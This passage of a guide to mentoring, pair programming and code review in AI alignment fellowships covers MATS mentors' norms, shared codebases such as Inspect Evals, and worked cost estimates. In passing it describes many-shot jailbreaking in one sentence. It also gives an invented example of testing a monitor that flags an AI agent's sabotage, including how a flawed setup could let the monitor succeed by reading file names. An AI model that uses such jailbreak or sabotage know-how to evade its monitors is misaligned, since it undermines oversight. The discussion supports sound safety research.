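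Next, the mentor asks how the classifier does on each label. It gets 180 of the 200 "hint" replies right but only 68 of the 200 "no hint" replies, so it is labelling most replies "hint". The fellow sorts the errors by confidence and opens the ten it was most confident about. All ten are short replies to law questions, with no working shown. She then remembers that she built the question file subject by subject, with 800 mathematics and science questions followed by 200 law questions. In mathematics, a reply with no working often meant that the model had taken the answer from the hint, but on law questions the model seldom shows working either way. The commenter had warned about a similar mistake, which is to treat the first few hundred items of an unshuffled dataset as a random sample of it.

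The fellow shuffles the questions, keeping both replies to a question on the same side of the split so that the classifier is never tested on a question from its training data. The new run takes four minutes. Meanwhile, at the mentor's request, she writes a baseline that sorts replies by length alone, following the rule Shlegeris described. The classifier scores 76% and the baseline 74%. With 400 test replies, a two-point gap could easily be chance. She cancels the 12 overnight runs and writes down a new question, whether the classifier can still find the hinted replies among replies of similar length.

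Anyone who later reads the code from this session can learn from its corrected split and short baseline. The code doesn't show that the mentor looked at the loss before the accuracy, or started with a wrong guess and dropped it as soon as one count ruled it out. It also doesn't show that the pair read actual replies before settling on an explanation, or that each check took a minute or two and might have made the next one unnecessary. The mentor also learned that the fellow had recorded the loss from the start but did not know what number to compare it with, which a slide showing 62% accuracy would not have revealed. A mentor could have asked the same questions by message, but each depended on the previous answer, so the exchange might have taken several days. By then, the 12 runs would have finished, and one of them might have scored well enough to look like progress.

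### What juniors pick up

Hughes and Perez published a former mentee's account of his current working habits, many of which are small. He keeps experiments running in terminal sessions that survive a lost connection, and he edits code directly on the remote machine because sending each fix through GitHub wastes time. He has shortcuts that copy a file's full path and list a folder's contents whenever he enters it. To debug, he often pauses the program at a chosen line and inspects the values there, which he finds quicker than printing them. A partner can notice any of these habits within minutes of watching someone work. They are unlikely to come up in a meeting about results, because the person who has them no longer thinks about them.

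Hughes credits the path shortcut to Ed Rees and says he has borrowed and adapted much of his setup over the years from Rees and others at Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company. He doesn't say whether he learned any of it while sharing a screen. A new fellow can now get most of it by reading his post and installing his configuration. Hughes advises adding shortcuts slowly, starting with the commands one runs most often, and a partner is well placed to notice which those are.

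Speed matters to mentors like Perez, who gives "getting ideas to work quickly" 70% of the weight when he describes a strong collaborator. But shortcuts are the easiest thing to learn, with or without pairing. The fellow in the constructed session would have lost little by typing more slowly. She needed to see what an experienced researcher does with a number that looks acceptable, which is harder to convey in a written tip. The commenter on the post comes close by advising readers to look at the model's transcripts, check that the losses and probabilities look reasonable, and investigate anything surprising. However, a newcomer may not know which results should be surprising.

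### How sessions go wrong

Some of the failures below come from researchers' and course participants' reports about their work, and others are inferences from how two people of unequal experience are likely to behave.

The senior researcher may take over. Deco, the ARENA participant who was often the weaker partner, described how this feels between newcomers, and a mentor's greater authority makes it harder for the junior to object. A mentor can suspect a takeover if the junior hasn't typed for 15 minutes or says "that makes sense" to everything. The surest sign is that the junior can't rerun the experiment the next day or explain why the pair made a change. Mentors can test for this at the end of a session by asking the junior to write the next step in their own words.

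Deference is a less obvious problem. If the senior researcher offers an explanation before the plot appears, the junior will tend to see it in the plot. In the constructed session, a simple count showed that the first guess was wrong, but not every guess is so easy to check. When the junior states a prediction first, the senior learns what the junior understands, and both learn whether the result is a surprise. If neither person says anything during a session that turns out to be wrong, the session has probably gone badly.

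Fellows also know that a mentor's opinion may decide whether they get an extension, a reference or a job, so they have a reason to tidy their work before a session. Tidying removes the errors and abandoned attempts that the mentor could have helped with. If a fellow brings only finished plots week after week, the mentor has reason to worry. Senior researchers can make it easier to show unfinished work by opening their own messy notebook in an early session.

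A capable pair can also work happily on the wrong thing. In Redwood's backdoor project, experienced researchers spent too long on a complicated method before learning that a simple one did better. The warning sign is a plot without a baseline. Pairs also tend to change several things at once, because each person has an idea and both seem quick to try. If the result improves and neither partner can say which change did it, they should undo the changes and add them back one at a time.

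Hughes and Perez warn that notebooks are notorious for bugs, such as those caused by running blocks of code out of order. Two people working fast, jumping between blocks and talking over each other, are especially likely to do this, and may end the hour with a figure that depends on a variable one of them has since deleted. Before they finish, the pair should restart the notebook and run it from top to bottom, and they shouldn't treat the figure as a result unless it stays the same.

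Finally, the sessions may stop. A mentor who has taken on too many people will cancel the long sessions first, because they are the easiest to postpone, and keep the short meetings. Pairing can end this way without anyone deciding to end it, and the fellow may not complain because the project still seems to be moving. An organizer can catch this by asking fellows for the date of their last pairing session with a senior researcher.

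## Which research code has to be reviewed, and when

Reviewing code is a waste of time if the researcher drops the idea after two days, but if three colleagues build on the same code for two months, skipping review can set them back by weeks. In workflow advice published in January 2025, Hughes and Perez divide research into two modes and ask for thorough review in only one.

### De-risk mode and extended project mode

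De-risk mode is for finding out quickly whether an idea is worth pursuing. The researcher usually works in a notebook, a file that holds code alongside its output and runs one block at a time, and skips extensive documentation and strict coding standards. Collaborators discuss goals and next steps instead of reviewing the code thoroughly. Perez does about 75% of his work in this mode. A notebook of about 50 lines was enough to de-risk many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. Anthropic's Alignment Science team also starts most of its alignment experiments this way and sometimes switches modes for larger, sustained efforts.

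Extended project mode is for long collaborations and for experiments that need expensive computing or complicated infrastructure. Researchers move their code out of notebooks into structured scripts and modules, and add code review, tests and version control. Hughes and Perez say that reviews of core functionality have found many bugs in their projects, and that a single bug can mean rerunning days or weeks of experiments. They give no counts, so it's unclear how often a review finds nothing.

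Some projects start in extended mode because they need heavy infrastructure from the first day. The others should switch once early experiments have shown that the idea works. Rewriting the notebook as a proper codebase often exposes bugs before any reviewer sees the code.

Under this rule, the rewrite will probably expose a bug that makes a bad idea look good. But when a good idea looks hopeless because of a bug, the researcher drops it and nobody opens the notebook again. A mentor can guard against this with little effort by asking a second person to read the code before a fellow abandons an idea that the mentor and fellow had both expected to work.

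In extended mode, Hughes and Perez often approve their own pull requests when these contain only notebooks and experiment scripts, but they want all the main contributors to look at core code. Each experiment has its own dated folder for light scripts and analysis notebooks, where copying code is fine. Core functionality belongs elsewhere in the codebase, so a reviewer can tell from a file's location how carefully to read it.

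However, the code that scores a model's replies may well be in an unreviewed analysis notebook. The function that counted "Actually, it is C" as an A would have been in such a notebook. A mentor who adopts this layout could treat any scoring function as core code, however short.

The two modes also fit some fields better than others. The commenter, presumably Neel Nanda, passed the advice on to the people he mentors but warned that interpretability projects are often in de-risk mode almost from start to finish. Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* also excludes interpretability from the work it covers. Under the Hughes and Perez rule, an interpretability fellow could finish a project without anyone having reviewed the code. Since the experiments take seconds or minutes to run, a colleague can rewrite the key experiment from its description and see whether the result is the same,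 which is better than reading the code.

A project also moves out of de-risk mode without anyone announcing it. Hughes and Perez allow researchers to copy and paste notebooks freely in that mode, so a paper's main figure may come from the fifth copy of a notebook written on the second day. Fellows are unlikely to notice because they are busy and the figure looks fine. It helps if the mentor says at the start what will trigger a review, such as a second person using the code or a figure going into the draft.

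### Where other groups draw the line

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, similarly distinguishes "individual sprint mode" from "standard mode" in its engineering guide. Hughes and Perez chose other names because much of their research can stay in de-risk mode for a long time. "Individual" also suggests one person working alone, while Hughes and Perez apply de-risk mode to groups.

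Their post doesn't give Apollo's review requirements, and neither does the description of Apollo Research's *Sample project*, a template that follows the guide. The template does show that Apollo automates some checks, with one command for types, style and layout and another that runs every test except the slow ones. Each project must also declare its privacy level in a file that lists everyone with access. The access list limits who can review the code, which matters to a fellow who wants comments from outside the project.

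Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, also automates checks on format, style and types. Researchers using its *template* practise trunk-driven development, merging small changes into one main version often instead of working for weeks on separate copies. The template includes a CODEOWNERS file, which GitHub uses to request reviews from particular people when particular files change. New projects are supposed to delete the file or replace it with their own, so each project decides whether to have standing reviewers.

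In *Processes*, the Institute for Disease Modeling, which works outside alignment, asks projects to define their scope, success criteria and roles during planning. It cites studies in which measures of how a team works predicted defects better than measures of code quality. It warns that such processes should never become a burden and that not all suit every project.

Modern Descartes' blog post *A Research Codebase Manifesto* divides code by folder. Core code is reviewed to engineering standards and should never be broken. Project folders, which each hold one to six months of work, are reviewed for correctness, with tests recommended but optional. Experimental code has the least protection, since people who change core code don't have to repair the experiments they break.

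The middle level is useful for fellowships because most fellowship projects last between two and six months. Hughes and Perez offer a choice between discussion and full engineering practice, and a fellow with ten weeks may reasonably find the second too much. In a review for correctness, the reviewer checks only whether the code measures what its author thinks it measures, and can ignore the clumsy names and repeated code that would otherwise take up many of the comments on a newcomer's work.

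Groups also differ on who reviews the leader's code. Under *Coding standards philosophy*, from the open medical AI research group MedARC, the project lead approves every pull request, including their own. This is quick and keeps one person responsible for the main version, but juniors never get to question the lead's code. *Code Review*, a handbook from the Stanford HPDS research lab, expects both junior and senior members to review code and have their own reviewed. The lab treats review partly as a test of whether code is understandable, so a junior who can't follow a senior's script has found something worth fixing.

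The same lab points out that its members may go weeks or months without writing code, and that they are tempted to finish an analysis before stopping for a review. By then the author has results and has probably told people about them, so an error found in review can invalidate a finding. Reviewing the first working version is kinder and saves work.

Google defines code review as a process in which someone other than the author examines the code. *Entries for September 2025* (2025), a personal site, reproduces a Google rule that code counts as reviewed if the author wrote it in a pair with someone qualified to review it. Code that a newcomer wrote with a qualified mentor would pass, but two newcomers who pair on a scoring function would still need a reviewer. The rule makes sense for bugs but is weaker for assumptions, because a partner who agreed to a bad choice during pairing is unlikely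 to object to it later.

Google also allows reviews in person, in which the reviewer asks questions and "the developer of the change speaks only when spoken to". This would work well with a fellow, because authors who explain their code as they scroll through it tend to describe what they meant to write, and the reviewer starts to see that instead of what they wrote.

None of these documents gives separate rules for the safety teams at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or covers any changes labs made to their review rules after the agent incidents of July to September 2026. Applicants to those safety teams can ask who approved the last change to the code that scores the team's experiments.

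### What shared codebases ask of a contributor

Fellows can also get code review by contributing to a codebase that many projects use. Hughes and Perez released one called safety-tooling, with tools for querying and fine-tuning language models. They set it up for MATS fellows whose mentors came from Anthropic's Alignment Science team and others. A project can include the shared tools without following strict engineering practices in its own code, so review applies only to the shared code, where a bug would spread to other projects.

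The release notes by Hughes, Paleka and colleagues, in *safety-research/safety-tooling*, credit 13 creators and list the changes as numbered pull requests. Hughes, the main author, opened the first, which added all the code at once. Although the project was new, he then opened separate pull requests even for small changes, to add a web address setting, rename a folder and update the instructions. The list doesn't show whether anyone else read them. Hughes and Perez invite outsiders to contribute, but their post doesn't explain how to make a first contribution.

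Inspect Evals, a larger shared codebase, has much more detailed rules. It is a public collection of tests for language models that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, created with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Organizations had each been building their own versions of the same benchmarks, with little peer review, and UK AISI wanted to change that.

Inspect Evals has also trained newcomers. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week cohorts in which one technical project manager oversaw five to ten volunteers. Each volunteer rebuilt an evaluation from a published paper for the collection. They first wrote a plan covering the scope, the scoring and how they would verify the result. The manager and a fellow volunteer reviewed the plan before any code was written, and later reviewed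 the draft pull request. Volunteers also worked in pairs to check each other's implementations on part of the data.

With ten volunteers and one evaluation each, the manager would have had 20 reviews to do in five weeks, or four a week. Few research mentors could manage that, but they could adopt the practice of reviewing the plan. A plan takes minutes to read, and a mistake in the planned scoring of replies is much easier to fix before the code is written.

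The maintainers' test of a finished evaluation was whether a leading model's score came within 5% of the published one. Contributors often couldn't afford to run the whole dataset, so they used a random sample costing at most $100 or covering 10 to 20% of the data. These two rules interact badly. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%, the tolerance means five percentage points, and the contributor runs 100 questions. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

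√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05,

or five points, so roughly one perfect implementation in three would miss the target by chance. With 400 questions the standard error halves, and only about one in 20 would miss. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that sampling adds noise and can miss rare cases. A miss therefore calls for a closer look, which the maintainers did require. They found misses fairly common, and blamed original authors who hadn't published settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. Passing isn't proof either, since a scoring bug that moves the result by three points would often go through.

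Inspect Evals has since stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors who have built one now add it to a register, and the maintainers accept fixes and updates to existing evaluations. In Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, they ask a contributor to:

1. open an issue that describes the bug and assign it to themselves;
2. write the fix, with tests for any logic that isn't trivial;
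3. run the tests, then run the evaluation itself on a few samples and, if relevant, read the transcripts;
4. raise the evaluation's version number if the change could affect its results or the way people call it;
5. run the automatic checks and open the pull request;
6. deal with comments from an automated reviewer that uses a language model, and then with those of a human reviewer, who usually responds within a couple of days.

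Contributors may use coding agents, but a human must review and test any agent-written code before submitting it. The maintainers also test contributions, but they warn that they can't find and fix every problem, and authors are responsible for addressing comments. Maintainers sometimes make small corrections to pull requests. This is sensible for formatting, but if a mentor corrected a fellow's scoring code this way, the fellow might never notice the mistake.

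The policy change removes a useful training exercise. Under the older procedure in Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, a human maintainer reviewed each new evaluation within a few days and suggested fixes before merging it. Before that review, authors checked whether the evaluation's name, dataset and scoring matched what it claimed to measure. The maintainers still offer their old code standards for self-review but no longer enforce them, and newcomers now have to find their own reviewers.

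Contributors to a shared project also depend on how fast its maintainers respond. By one undated count, UK AISI's *Inspect AI* (2024), the framework that runs these evaluations, had received 1,613 pull requests from 155 authors, and the requests closed after about 24 hours on average. An outsider may wait longer, because regular developers who merge their own changes within minutes lower the average.

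### What automatic checks leave to the reviewer

Programs can handle much of what a reviewer might complain about. Hughes and Perez recommend pre-commit hooks, small programs that run each time the author records a change and block it until the author fixes the problems they find. A linter finds syntax errors and unused variables. A formatter lays out everyone's code the same way, so reviewers see only changes that matter and don't argue with authors about line breaks. Apollo and Palisade add a type checker, which catches mistakes such as passing a word to a function that takes a number.

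Notebooks need special treatment because their files store outputs alongside the code. Rerunning a notebook can produce new plots and numbers that show up as changes, and a reviewer may have to scroll through pages of them to find one edited formula. Hughes and Perez use nbstripout, a hook that removes the outputs, and ReviewNB, a tool for reviewing notebooks on GitHub. The researcher who left the long list of tips under their post prefers notebooks that are plain Python files with markers between the blocks, because these work well with version control.

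Without the outputs, the reviewer can't see the result, so the author should paste the main figure and a few sample replies into the pull request description. A reviewer can often tell from an odd figure which function to read first.

The hooks can't tell whether an experiment is sound. The function that took the first capital letter from A to D would pass all of them. A test would catch it only if someone had thought of a reply beginning with "Actually", and an author who had thought of it would have written the function differently. The commenter's list of mistakes includes several more that leave no error message:

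| Mistake | What it does | Where a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a chat model without its official template | The model gets input in a format it was not trained on, and its answers may get worse | The function that builds the prompts |
| Leaving out the token that marks the end of a reply in training data | The model may not learn when to stop | The script that prepares the dataset |
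| Using Python's built-in hash to label saved replies | The labels can differ between runs, so the program may not find the replies it saved | The code that saves and loads replies |
| Testing only at temperature 1 | The model may score lower than it would at a less random setting | The settings for the evaluation |

A reviewer who knows these four mistakes can check for them in a few minutes, and a newcomer can learn to do the same. A programme could give its fellows a list like this one and ask them to review each other's code against it, even before they have the experience to spot the mistakes without it.

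Small pull requests help as much as the tools do. Hughes and Perez ask authors to split features, experiments and bug fixes into separate pull requests, because reviewers are less likely to check thoroughly when there are masses of new files. Newcomers often work alone for weeks, then submit everything together and get only a minor comment, such as one about a variable name.

### What review comments teach

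Hughes, a former MATS fellow, comes closest to giving a junior's account of what code review teaches. He and Perez recommend contributing to safety-tooling as a way to learn code review, testing and modular design, and as good preparation for a job at a lab such as Anthropic. But they are inviting others to contribute, and Hughes doesn't describe a review comment that changed how he works. ARENA's participants have described what they gained from their partners in much more detail. Abbas and colleagues report that structured cohorts let them accept more contributions without losing quality, but give no measure of what the volunteers learned.

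An invented example shows what a good review comment might teach. A fellow has fine-tuned a model and wants to know whether it now refuses more harmful requests. She sends it the same 500 requests before and after the training, and refusals rise from 24% to 31%. Two other fellows want to use her code, so she moves it out of her notebook and opens a 90-line pull request, which passes the hooks. The reviewer notices that her function returns an empty reply when a request fails, and asks how the scorer counts empty replies.

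She finds that the scorer counts empty replies as compliance because they contain no refusal phrases. An outage during the first run had caused 100 of the 500 requests to fail, so her 120 refusals were 24% of the requests but 30% of the 400 replies that came back. Nothing failed in the second run, which had 155 refusals out of 500, or 31%. With the failed requests excluded, the rise between runs is one percentage point instead of seven.

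The reviewer then asks which requests failed. If a safety filter blocked them, they are probably the most harmful ones, and leaving them out would bias the figure in another way. She reruns all 100 and adds a line that prints the number of failures after every run.

The reviewer's question made her follow a reply through her own code, and she is more likely to do that again when nobody asks. Telling her to return a special value for failed requests would have fixed the bug faster, but she would have learned only a fact about one function. A reviewer who is short of time can give instructions about style and save the questions for anything that affects a number.

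Newcomers also need to know which comments matter. Inspect Evals' reviewers often use Conventional Comments, which start with a label such as "question", "issue" or "nitpick". Without labels, a fellow may fix the easy problems and misjudge the one that undermines the result.

Written comments stay attached to the code, so they give organizers a record that pairing doesn't. If a reviewer asks about failed requests in week three, the organizer can check whether the fellow's next pull request counts them. A fellow who gets the same comment three times isn't learning from it, and the reviewer should probably pair with them for 20 minutes.

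### When a review pays for itself

The hours a review can save depend on the chance that the code contains a serious bug, the chance that the reviewer catches it, and the hours the team would otherwise lose. Counting errors alone, a review is worth doing when

chance of a serious bug × chance of catching it × hours lost > hours spent on the review.

Suppose the code has a 10% chance of containing a serious bug, a reviewer catches half of such bugs, and the review takes 1.5 hours of the reviewer's and author's combined time. The review then saves time on average only if the team would lose more than 1.5 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50) = 30 extra hours by finding the bug late, about three-quarters of a working week. A bug that crashes the program at once wastes almost no extra hours, because the team finds it right away.

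None of these numbers comes from a study, so it is worth changing them to see what happens:

| Assumption | Calculation | Hours at stake must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.5 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50) | 30 |
| The pull request is huge and the reviewer catches only 20% of serious bugs | 1.5 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20) | 75 |
| Tests have already removed half of the serious bugs | 1.5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.50) | 60 |
| Tests have removed half, and the review takes 45 minutes | 0.75 ÷ (0.05 × 0.50) | 30 |
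| A second reviewer reads the code after the first | 1.5 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50) | 60 |
| The author has to stop work for four hours while waiting | 5.5 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50) | 110 |
| The author is new and the chance of a serious bug is 30% | 1.5 ÷ (0.30 × 0.50) | 10 |
| The author learns something worth one hour | (1.5 − 1) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50) | 10 |

Waiting for review raises the threshold for requiring it more than anything else in the table. This supports Hughes and Perez's advice to make reviewing and merging pull requests the team's first priority, though they recommend it so that everyone has the latest code and avoids conflicting changes. A fellow can avoid most of the lost time by having another task ready.

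It is hard to justify a second reviewer only by the errors they would catch. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss bugs independently, but two people with the same training will often overlook the same ones, so the true threshold is higher than 60 hours. Of the reasons Hughes and Perez give for asking all core contributors to look at core code, the stronger is that contributors learn the new code they will be using.

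Review is justified at lower stakes for newcomers than for anyone else. With a 30% chance of a serious bug and an hour's worth of learning, it is worthwhile once the work at stake exceeds 0.5 ÷ (0.30 × 0.50), or a little over three hours. Perez can work without thorough review most of the time partly because he has run many experiments and knows what a wrong result looks like. A fellow in the first month who copies his habits makes more mistakes and gives up more learning. Mentors could therefore review a newcomer's first few notebooks even in de-risk mode, and stop when the comments become trivial.

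The hours at stake also grow as people reuse code. Suppose that each experiment using a scoring function would take five hours to redo if the function were wrong. On the starting assumptions, a review breaks even at six experiments, when the potential loss is 30 hours, and becomes worthwhile at the seventh. If nobody edits the function in that time, a team that reviews code only after edits won't review it.

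Mentors' time is scarcer than fellows'. At MATS, ten one-hour reviews would use up the minimum mentor time for a ten-week programme. If a mentor's hour is worth three of a fellow's, a review that uses one hour of the mentor's time and half an hour of the fellow's takes the equivalent of 3.5 fellow-hours, which raises the threshold for review from 30 hours to 70. Another fellow working from a list of common mistakes can do most routine reviews in much less than 3.5 fellow-hours each. The mentor can then read the code behind the one or two results that the paper depends on, preferably before the most expensive run.

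## What mentors check when they do not read the code

A mentor with an hour a week for a fellow usually spends it discussing results. The fellow shows plots, explains how the experiment worked and argues for the next one. The mentor can supervise a whole project this way without opening its code. Ethan Perez describes this approach in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, which he published in February 2024 and has since revised. He follows its norms on most projects he supervises outside Anthropic and suggests them as defaults for new mentors, including those at MATS.

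### Perez's norms

A project under Perez runs like this:

1. The team opens a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and posts everything about the project there.
2. After each full day of work, the fellow posts a short update covering what they did last and how it went, what they will do next, and any blockers, including doubts.
3. Before the weekly meeting, the fellow makes slides with plots and tables, a ranked list of next steps, and questions for the others.
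4. In the meeting, the fellow decides what to present and either allots time to each point or starts with the most important.
5. At least once every four weeks, the fellow books a one-to-one meeting with Perez, even if there seems to be nothing to discuss.
6. The fellow books extra meetings whenever they would help. A full-time fellow also meets other collaborators at least once a week without him.

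The daily update limits how long a fellow can spend on the wrong thing. Perez skims the updates and doesn't always reply, and he may take up to a week to answer a message. But without the updates, the weekly meeting would be his main chance to redirect a fellow, and one who chose badly the day after it could lose most of a week. He asks for full context in each update because he supervises many projects and forgets details. One or two missing facts about a run can make its result impossible to interpret, and he may not look again for another 12 hours.

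The monthly one-to-one is for problems that people don't raise in a group, such as trouble with a collaborator. Perez loosens the norms for people with at least two first-author or co-first-author machine-learning papers, who can work more independently. If the median fellow has one such paper, as estimated, at least half of fellows don't meet that threshold.

Fellows don't use all the meeting time available to them. A commenter who was then one of Perez's Astra fellows thought that Perez's collaborators in MATS and Astra routinely booked too few meetings and underrated how much overcommunicating with him helped. Perez reports the same problem and says that almost nobody has booked too many. Fellows may think they need a finished result to justify a meeting. A mentor who copies these norms could put a weekly meeting in the calendar and let fellows cancel it, so that nobody has to decide whether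 their problem is big enough to book one.

Slides also take time to make. James Chua, a MATS alumnus who works under the alignment researcher Owain Evans, at first spent one or two days on each deck and now spends half a day. A reader of his advice objected that nobody should waste an hour to save the audience five minutes. Chua defends the time spent because making the slides showed him that his error bars were too wide or that he had no control condition. In *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, Chua and Hughes also suggest asking a friend with the same mentor to look at the deck, because the friend can guess the mentor's questions.

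### What the weighting rewards

Perez gives rough weights to what makes a strong collaborator:

| Criterion | Weight | What doing very well looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | Reporting whether an idea worked the day after agreeing to try it |
| Getting things to work | 25% | Finding out why a method fails and fixing it |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% | Proposing next steps that need only minor feedback |
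| High-level direction | 10% | Spotting a good project and building a prototype without asking |
| Communicating ideas clearly | 5% | Sending messages and plots that take little time to understand |
| Other | 5% | Helping teammates, taking feedback well |

The first two rows make up the 70% for getting ideas to work quickly. Code quality has no row of its own and comes under implementation speed. Perez wants collaborators to favour speed heavily until poor code or tooling noticeably slows the project, and then to improve the code. Under this rule, nobody tidies a script that runs once. The rule also doesn't prompt anyone to look for silent errors, because a wrong script that runs quickly is harder to notice than a messy one that slows people down.

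The second row has a similar gap. If a collaborator is trying to raise a number, Perez wants it to rise, but a scoring bug can raise it just as a good method can.

Communication gets only 5%, although most of the norms are about it. This may be because Perez asks everyone for the updates and slides, so these do less to distinguish a strong collaborator from an average one.

The weights describe a target, and Perez adjusts them by role. He counts execution more for first-time researchers because he often sets their direction himself. After five years of research, he had only recently begun to meet some of the criteria, and about six months in he was bad at implementation speed. He thinks most people can do well with six to 18 months of practice. A 12-week fellowship is less than half of even six months, so a mentor shouldn't use the weights to grade a fellow at the end of one. A reader of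 Perez's post has asked whether speed still deserves so much weight when AI agents can run the experiments.

### Learning judgement from corrected next steps

Perez asks fellows to propose what to do next every time they show a result. The fellow has looked at the data most closely, and a supervisor finds it easier to rank a list than to invent one. The supervisor can also see from the list how the fellow thinks. If the fellow ranks a large run above a small test that could make it unnecessary, the supervisor can correct the reasoning as well as the order. Perez hopes the fellow's list will eventually be better than his own.

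The method works because it gives feedback sooner than research does. In his 2025 post series *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda points out that a researcher can wait months to learn whether an idea was good. A fellow who brings three ranked steps to each of ten weekly meetings gets feedback on about 30 judgements, though it comes from a mentor's opinion rather than from experimental results. *Research Taste Exercises* describes a similar exercise in which a mentor rates each of the junior's research ideas from 1 to 10, and the two discuss the ones on which they disagree.

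Perez advises people learning from a mentor to build a strong mental model of what the mentor would say about the next steps, the results and their weaknesses. Nanda describes a method in which the junior predicts the mentor's answer, and the reasons for it, before asking a question. If the mentor answers differently, the junior works out what the mentor knew or noticed, then repeats the argument in their own words and asks what is missing.

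An accurate model of how a mentor thinks includes the mentor's mistakes. After Perez explained in an interview how he chooses projects, a commenter wrote that others should not imitate him, because starting from whatever seems quick and easy leads to work that someone else would have done anyway. Perez replied that he should have added some caveats, and that they probably disagreed about whether alignment research is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. He had already said in the interview that juniors need a mentor's feedback on direction for his approach to work well, and that some people learned from him and then left to do research differently.

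Nanda also tells juniors with good mentors to feel free to deviate from the mentors' advice, because juniors know far more about their specific problem. Predicting a mentor's answer is therefore a good way for juniors to find out what they have missed, but they still have to decide whether the mentor is right.

### A constructed update

In this invented example, a fellow is testing a monitor, a language model that reads records of an AI agent's work and flags suspected sabotage. On Tuesday evening she posts:

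- Last: gave the monitor the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. It caught 41 of 50 sabotaged runs, up from 31 with actions alone.
- Next: (1) repeat with three other models as the monitor; (2) fine-tune the monitor; (3) try both versions on honest runs.
- Blockers: none, but step 1 will take two days.

Her mentor replies that step 3 should come first. A monitor that flagged every run would catch all 50 sabotaged ones, so the rise from 31 to 41 could just mean that the monitor now flags more runs of every kind. Testing it on honest runs takes an hour and might make the two days unnecessary.

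She tests both versions of the monitor on 50 honest runs. The version that sees only actions flags five of them, and the version that also sees the reasoning flags 14. The monitor gives each run a suspicion score, so she raises the second version's cutoff until it also flags only five honest runs. It now catches 33 sabotaged runs, two more than the version without the reasoning.

She then adds error bars of 1.96 standard errors on each side, as Chua and Hughes do for proportions. With 50 runs, the bars extend about 13 percentage points each way, much more than the four-point gap between the two versions. She postpones work on the other models and reads the reasoning from the 14 honest runs that the monitor flagged.

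The fellow had thought of the right experiment but ranked it last. The mentor could have saved the two days by just telling her to do step 3 first, but knowing the reason will help her on other projects. Before her next update, she can ask what a useless method would score on her measure, and guess whether the mentor will object.

### How other mentors' norms compare

According to *Applying to MATS*, mentors differ in how much they direct the work and whether they discuss the broad framing or technical details. Several have published what they offer:

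| Mentor | Scheduled time | Between meetings | What they discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez (2024, later revised) | Weekly project meeting; one-to-one at least every four weeks | Near-daily written updates; extra meetings on request | Slides, ranked next steps |
| Nanda (for January to March 2026) | An hour and a half a week per pair | Some Slack support | Strategy, experimental design, alternative explanations |
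| MATS control stream (summer 2026) | One hour a week | Daily Slack updates encouraged; replies usually within two days | The fellow's research log, high-level guidance |
| Arthur Conmy (summer 2026) | One hour a week, in a group | Fairly frequent ad hoc meetings | Project ideas, research obstacles |
| Alex Turner and Alex Cloud (summer 2026) | About 45 minutes a week with each of them, plus a team lunch | Not stated | Not stated |

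Individual attention varies more than the scheduled hours suggest. *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud* describes a stream in which each fellow gets about 90 minutes a week alone with a mentor. An hour-long meeting for four fellows comes to 15 minutes each, although everyone also hears the mentor's comments on the other projects. Turner and Cloud contrast their stream with a weekly half-hour call with a remote mentor. They are recruiting and chose which testimonials to quote, but the testimonials describe more than technical help. One former fellow says that Turner's calm made it easy to have many ideas and change direction often.

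Nanda says his main role is to lend fellows his research taste while they develop their own. Former fellows have told him that he is good at finding weaknesses in their work, but also that he expects independence and can be blunt. He lets applicants use language models to write their code but holds them responsible for its quality.

Conmy, a former mentee of Nanda's who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, expects fellows to arrive able to work fast. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, he says he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to execute quickly. A newcomer who mainly needs to learn to write experiments may therefore do better with another mentor.

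The control stream's mentor probably learns more from its research log than they would from slides. Chua and Hughes advise fellows to show their best setup first and keep failed ones in backup slides. That is sensible when time is short, but a daily log also lets the mentor see how many setups the fellow tried.

### What this supervision can miss

Perez's norms never call for him to open the code, and a wrong result can pass every check in them. Suppose the monitor in the example had flagged no extra honest runs, and the gain of ten sabotaged runs had held up. Suppose also that the fellow's code put each run's file name above the agent's reasoning, and the names of the sabotaged files began with "sabotage". The monitor could then identify the sabotaged runs from their file names. The sample size and baseline would look fine, and the slide would show a correct prompt template with a placeholder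 for the run, so the file names would not appear.

Anyone who read one complete prompt would see the mistake. Chua and Hughes tell fellows to always include the prompt, so that people in the meeting can criticize the experiment itself. One reader adds that real prompts and outputs make it harder to fool yourself. The fellow should copy the prompt from the saved record of a run, because the prompt in the script may differ from what the model received.

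Mentors also tend to ask different questions about good and bad results. Chua and Hughes expect the mentor to ask about sanity checks and controls if an experiment worked, and to help find out why if it didn't. Mentors and fellows are therefore more likely to look for a bug that lowers the new method's score than for one that lowers the baseline's score, which makes the new method look successful. The fellow can reduce this bias by reading as many outputs from the baseline as from the new method.

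A mentor who sees only the best setup can't tell how lucky it was. If a fellow tries ten setups that do nothing, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than the baseline, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%,

assuming that the ten results are independent. The error bars on the slide don't account for this. A fellow can write the number of setups on the slide and rerun the best one on new samples before anyone relies on it. This matters more when a fellow works as fast as Perez would like, with too many results for a weekly meeting, because the fellow then chooses which ones the mentor sees.

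Nanda's defence is to look for other explanations. He often dismisses papers because he can see a simple, boring explanation that was not tested. In *My Research Process* he says that telling people to be more sceptical doesn't work well, so he recommends specific habits, such as picking case studies at random and asking another researcher or a language model for alternative hypotheses. He also warns that being sloppy to go faster can introduce bugs that take time to fix later. A mentor who sees only a plot can suggest alternative explanations, but is unlikely to guess that a file name is in the prompt.

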